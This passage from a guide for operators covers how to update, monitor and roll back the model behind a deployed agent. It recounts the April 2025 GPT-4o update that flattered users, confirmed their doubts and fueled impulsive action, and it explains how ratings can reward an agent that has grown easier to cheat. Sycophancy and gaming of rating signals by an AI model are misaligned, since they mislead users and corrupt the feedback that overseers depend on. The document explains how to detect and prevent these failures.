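### Where fairness is already a legal duty

Fairness is different because the law often requires it, whether or not the operator has a change procedure. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating against applicants because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion, and employment law forbids similar discrimination in hiring. These duties still apply when the model is replaced. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarizes it, also leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged. An operator whose agent makes lending or hiring decisions should therefore test them for unequal treatment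 with every update, even a planned one.

Suppliers are also protected by an 1866 US civil rights law that gives people the same right to make contracts regardless of race. If the procurement agent gave suppliers smaller orders because their owners' names suggested a particular race, the company could be breaking the law. Favoring long-standing suppliers over new ones is usually legal, so the limit on that order gap is mostly a matter of the operator's own policy. The operator should keep the two kinds of test separate in the change record, because a 5-point tolerance margin for racial discrimination would be written evidence that it had decided to accept some.

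Testing matched pairs that vary only the supplier's name can't prove that the name makes no difference at all. The operator can state in the record that any difference it can distinguish from noise will stop the release, and report how large a difference the test could have missed. Names influenced nearly all the models that Pires and colleagues studied, so the old version may fail this test too. If it does, the operator needs to fix the problem now, without waiting for the next update.

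Testing for discrimination can raise a legal problem, because the tester may need to know the race or religion of real people, which European law protects as especially sensitive data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act widened the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most tests before release can avoid the problem by using invented names, but they can't show how the agent treats the actual suppliers, whose names, locations and writing styles may give the model other clues.

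## Releasing, monitoring and reversing an update

Tests before release use invented or recorded cases, so they can't show the operator how real suppliers and colleagues will respond to the new version until it starts dealing with them. Releasing the update in stages limits the harm from unexpected problems. The new version first runs alongside the old one without suppliers or colleagues seeing its output, then handles a small share of cases, and finally takes over all of them.

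### Three stages of release

In the first stage, often called a shadow run, both versions receive every new message, but the harness carries out only the old version's decisions. The new version can look things up, but the harness blocks its payments and emails. The table shows all three stages for the procurement agent.

| Stage | What the operator measures | What stops it | What it can't show |
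|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | How often the two versions decide differently on today's cases, and in which direction | An attempt to pay against the company's records; many replies with no clear decision; a run of differences that staff can't justify | How suppliers and departments respond to the new version |
| Small share of cases | Promises kept, complaints, requests granted, deliveries after advance payments | A broken promise or a payment against the records | Small changes in rates; effects that appear only when everyone deals with the new version |
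| All cases | The same, plus scheduled tests | A measure outside its limits, once a repeat test confirms it | What the old version would have done with the same cases |

A shadow run works like a replay but uses today's cases, so it can cover conditions that the recorded cases may not include, such as a shortage that began last week. No one responds to the new version's decisions, just as when single decisions are scored from a log.

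The second stage involves real people, but usually too few to check a tolerance margin. The procurement agent gets about 40 justified requests for stock a month. If each version handled half of them, the difference between their sharing rates would have a standard error of about 15 points after a month, so a 5-point fall would be too small to detect. If an agent receives 10,000 refund requests a week, however, giving the new version 5% of them for a week yields 500 cases, enough to measure its refund rate to within about 4 points.

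For most agents, then, the second stage is mainly a search for things that should never happen. Even there, a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the agent breaks a promise in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing no broken promise in $n$ independent cases is

$$(1-p)^n$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 40 cases without a broken promise, the true rate could still be as high as 7%.

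The operator should assign each supplier or department to one version instead of assigning each message at random. A supplier who deals with a different version every day can't tell what to expect from either. The procurement agent's operator could start with two of the twelve suppliers and one department, chosen at random, because picking the friendliest suppliers would make the new version look better than it is. The operator should also give the new version its own copy of the memory, or the old version will act on the new one's notes.

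Some companies already release changes in this way. Tetrate sells software that picks a model for each request. Marshall reports that its co-founder, Varun Talwar, told an audience in October that customers try the automatic choice with one team first, then extend it if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. Checking these two things would not show whether the agent had become more gullible or less fair.

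### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failed update went through several checks, including a trial with users, but still reached everyone with a serious fault in its social behavior. These details come from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which calls its explanation of the causes an early assessment.

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts,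 fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI put the good results ahead of their impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

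The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which they did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might not have revealed the fault earlier. OpenAI judges such trials by users' ratings, their preferences between two answers, and how much they use the model. Ratings had also been part of the training reward, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to earn good ratings, and a more flattering model should do well on that measure.

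User ratings can rise when an update makes an agent too trusting. Suppose suppliers rate the procurement agent after each exchange, giving it an average of 4.5 out of 5 when it pays in advance and 3 when it refuses. The old version approves 20% of unsound requests for advance payment and the new one approves 60%. The average rating from suppliers who make such requests would rise from 3.3 to 3.9, although the agent has become much easier to cheat. The operator should use ratings to learn what suppliers like, but judge decisions about advance payment by whether the goods arrived.

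OpenAI announced several reforms:

- **Blocking launches:** it would treat problems such as deception, made-up facts and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even without an exact measure and even if user trials look good.
- **Testing:** it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its trials and give more weight to what expert testers notice.
- **Volunteers:** it would sometimes let users who sign up try a version before the launch.
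- **Announcements:** it would tell users about small updates too, including their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

An operator can easily copy the rule about testers' doubts. If experienced buyers say the new version feels wrong, the operator could delay the next stage for a week to collect examples. The tester can turn these into new cases and run both versions on them. This way, the doubts are taken seriously, but a vague feeling can't block an update forever.

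### Changes behind an unchanged name

Staged release works only for updates that the operator knows about. Researchers have repeatedly measured different behavior under the same model name. They have much less evidence that a provider secretly replaced the model, and whether a replacement counts as secret depends partly on what the provider had promised about the name.

Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user who gets drawn into conspiracy theories or shows signs of mania, and graded the replies over 20 turns. They tested ChatGPT-5 in October 2025 through its API, the interface that software uses to call a model, and compared the results with an earlier benchmark's mid-August run, using the same 14 opening messages. In August, the model showed about ten times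 as much harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside help. In October, the helpful behavior was more common. ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same in both months, so differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the change.

Kirgis and colleagues present the reversal as an example of a model changing while its name stays the same. But they tested `gpt-5-chat-latest`, which OpenAI says points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. An operator who builds an agent on such a name accepts that the model may change without notice.

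Chat products promise even less. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to five chatbot setups twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. Three services changed during that time:

- **Mistral:** confidence ratings fell by about one point on a five-point scale when the company moved the account to a new interface. On every day after the move, they were lower than on any day before it. Mistral had announced the move but did not state which model ran behind the new interface.
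- **Claude Sonnet 5:** on six days in September, it gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January. On those days, its comments were about 16% longer and it expected less from the reforms.
- **Claude Opus 5:** on five days in September, it gave neutral scores much more often. Their share rose from 0.3% to 8% at one effort setting and from 2.5% to 14% at another. It returned to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

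For Sonnet 5, Vasilyev infers that Anthropic served a different model or configuration on those days, which fits the evidence but is still a guess. Vasilyev gives no cause for the shift in Opus 5. Companies can change the instructions, tools and routing behind a chat product without changing the model, so these shifts may not have affected agents that use the same models through an API.

A change in behaviour is more worrying when the model's name stays the same. Huang (2026) reports in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that Anthropic says it doesn't alter the model behind an existing name, but that changes to the surrounding systems, such as safety filters, can cause minor differences. Huang compared matched answers to moral dilemmas that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in June and August 2026. With reasoning off, the effect of answer order fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091. The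 effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, was 0.273 in both months, so a monitor that tracked only this effect would have missed the change.

The first comparison used only 11 groups of questions, but two larger ones found drops of 41% to 48%. In the same period, the model also began to refuse two dilemmas about animals. At the low effort setting, it reasoned in 59% of runs at first and in none later. That could matter for an agent, because even a few sentences of reasoning greatly changed how Kaplan's fine-tuned model behaved. Huang concludes that behavior drifted while the model's name stayed the same, but doesn't claim to know which part of the system caused the drift.

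Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Liu used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to judge the answers of another model, which could answer in 11 styles and used a style more often after the judge had preferred it. Liu then measured how far the preferences this second model had learned on one kind of task carried over to another. The measure averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu calls a silent update the only plausible explanation.

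Another plausible explanation is a problem with the proxy, the outside service that forwarded both sets of runs to OpenAI. It may have sent the June requests to a different model or failed to return usable verdicts. Exactly zero in eight runs of a procedure that involves random choices looks more like a fault than a change in the model's preferences. On June 27, Liu again got a strong effect from the same dated version through a different service.

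Larger monitoring projects suggest that some kind of change is common among hosted models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. A change can occur without a new model. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) detected a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

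Whether the provider changed the model, a filter or a machine makes no difference to the people who deal with an agent, but it matters to the operator, who has to choose a remedy. For example, changing the agent's instructions won't help much if a proxy is sending requests to the wrong model.

### A monitoring routine

An operator can monitor an agent by running a lightweight check that flags any change in the model's output, repeating a small set of social test cases on a schedule, and taking measurements from the agent's real work.

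For the alarm, Leshin and colleagues send an endpoint a fixed set of prompts every few hours, 800 short requests in all. They convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content and compare the new replies with the baseline replies, prompt by prompt:

$$E = 2\,\overline{\lVert x-y\rVert} - \overline{\lVert x-x'\rVert} - \overline{\lVert y-y'\rVert}$$

The first term is twice the average distance between an old reply $x$ and a new reply $y$. The other two are the average distances between pairs of old replies and between pairs of new ones. If nothing has changed, old and new replies are about as far apart as two old ones, so $E$ is close to zero. The program shuffles the old and new replies together many times, recalculating $E$ each time, to find out how large it could be by chance.

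When Leshin and colleagues changed models on their own servers, the next check detected a switch to a new version, a compressed copy or different server software. Detecting a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks. These checks are less useful when the service is always unstable. For one model hosted by DeepInfra, nearly every check reported a change.

Chauvin and colleagues' method is far cheaper, costing about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. It sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the first piece of its reply. However, only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the reply. It searches for prompts on which two possible replies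 are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can alter which one is more likely.

None of these alarms can tell the operator whether the agent now shares less stock. For that, it needs the second part of the routine, a fixed selection from its standing tests. Suppose it reruns 50 cases every night, and two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on 10% of them. The difference between two nights then has a standard error of

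$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{50}} \approx 4.5 \text{ points}$$

so with 80% power, a comparison of single nights can detect a shift of about 13 points. Comparing a week of nights with a baseline week reduces the standard error to 1.7 points and the detectable shift to about 5. At 15 cents a case, the earlier estimate for a game, this would cost about \$2,700 a year.

Frequent checks help catch temporary changes. The six days on which Sonnet 5 behaved differently fell within a single week, so a weekly check would have fallen on at most one of them. But nightly checks at the 5% level would cause about 18 false alarms a year, which the sequential test described earlier avoids.

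The operator should run the cases through the agent's real harness, because how a model is accessed can affect its behavior. In Kirgis and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT-4o showed 1.7 times as much harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT itself. The operator can also run the cases with both a saved copy of the agent's memory and the current one. If the results shift only with the current memory, the agent's own notes are the likely cause, and the model probably hasn't changed.

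Leshin and colleagues' program replaces its baseline each time it detects a change, which makes the next change easier to see. But the operator should also keep comparing with the original baseline, as it does for successive updates.

The third part, live measures, covers people and situations missing from the test cases. Each count needs the right denominator, as does the count of broken truces in Vending-Bench.

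| Live measure | Divide by | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Advance payments with no delivery | Advance payments due for delivery | The result arrives weeks after the decision |
| Broken agreements | Agreements made | The agent may keep more promises because it makes only easy ones |
| Refunds and credits given | Valid claims | The agent may wrongly reject claims, which then don't count as valid |
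| Complaints | Exchanges | People who gain from a fault rarely complain about it |

Live measures also change with the season and the market. If a flood closes a factory, deliveries will fail whichever version of the model approved the payments. Someone who knows the business should therefore read a random sample of perhaps 20 of the agent's conversations every week. In the GPT-4o case, people who tried the model by hand noticed a problem that the measurements had not shown.

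When the alarm or a live measure signals a change, the operator can rerun the nightly cases to rule out a temporary fault, then run the full tests. Meanwhile, a person can approve the agent's riskiest decisions. The operator should save the date, the model name and the raw replies, because the provider will need them to investigate.

### What a rollback can't undo

The obvious response to a failed update is to return to the old version. In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey, described earlier, 45% of the respondents whose company had replaced a model said that they either had to do rework after performance dropped or went back to the old model. The survey combines these two answers, so the number who went back is unknown. The other 55% said the new model performed at least as well as the old one, but some of those models may have a social regression that nobody has measured.

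A rollback is possible only while the old version is still available. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, but it plans to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027. An operator that moves from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 now will have about nine months to switch back.

Platforms that resell models may drop them before the developer does. On July 31, GitHub (2026) told users of its coding assistant, Copilot, that it would remove Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on September 1, and listed Opus 4.7 among three suggested replacements. On September 3, GitHub (2026) announced that it would also remove Opus 4.7 on October 2. Anyone who had followed the suggestion to use Opus 4.7 had to switch again within weeks, although Anthropic plans to offer that model until at least April 2027.

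The procurement agent's operator has 61 days before its provider retires the old version. It could use them like this:

| Days | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–14 | Standing tests and review |
| 15–21 | Shadow run |
| 22–42 | Two suppliers and one department |
| 43–61 | All cases, with the old version on standby |

This leaves less than three weeks in which the new version handles everything and the operator can still go back. If a supplier takes a month to deliver, this period will end before the operator knows whether the first advance payments in that stage were sound. Any delay shortens the period further, and 36% of the respondents whose company had replaced a model said the swap took more than a month of extra engineering. An operator short of time should cut the shadow run first, because the replayed cases have already covered most of what that run measures.

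The old version may also behave differently from how the operator remembers it, as Sonnet 4.6 did in Huang's comparison. The operator can check whether it still matches its baseline by running a few of the nightly cases on it during the standby period.

Even if staff restore the old model exactly, it will still read the notes that the new version wrote. Suppose the new version has written 200 notes in three months. Deleting them all would remove its harsh opinions of some suppliers, but also facts the old version needs, such as who has already received a payment. If the harness labels each note with the version that wrote it, staff can find the new version's notes, keep the facts and review the opinions.

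The new version will also have made commitments. It may have promised a supplier orders of 2,000 boxes a month until June in return for a lower price. If the old version has no record of this and divides the next order among three suppliers, the original supplier will see that the company has broken its promise, which may be legally binding. The harness should record every commitment in a list that both versions can read. Before a rollback, a person can review the open commitments and decide how to honor or renegotiate them.

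Engineers often rewrite an agent's instructions to suit the new model, so changing only the model name back would combine the old model with instructions that nobody has tested on it. The operator should save the instructions, tools and settings together with the model version and restore them as a set. If a change can't be reversed, such as a new format for the price files, the operator should test the old version with it.

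A quick fix to the instructions, like OpenAI's on that Sunday night, needs testing too. If the operator tells the procurement agent to be more careful with money, the agent may refuse more unsound payments, but it may also refuse sound ones or stop sharing stock. The fix can limit the damage for a night or two while the tester runs the standing cases.

If the old version is no longer available, the operator can switch to another model, but would have to test that change too. Taking away the powers that the new version misuses is usually safer. For example, the agent could keep ordering packaging at agreed prices while staff decide on advance payments and requests for scarce stock.
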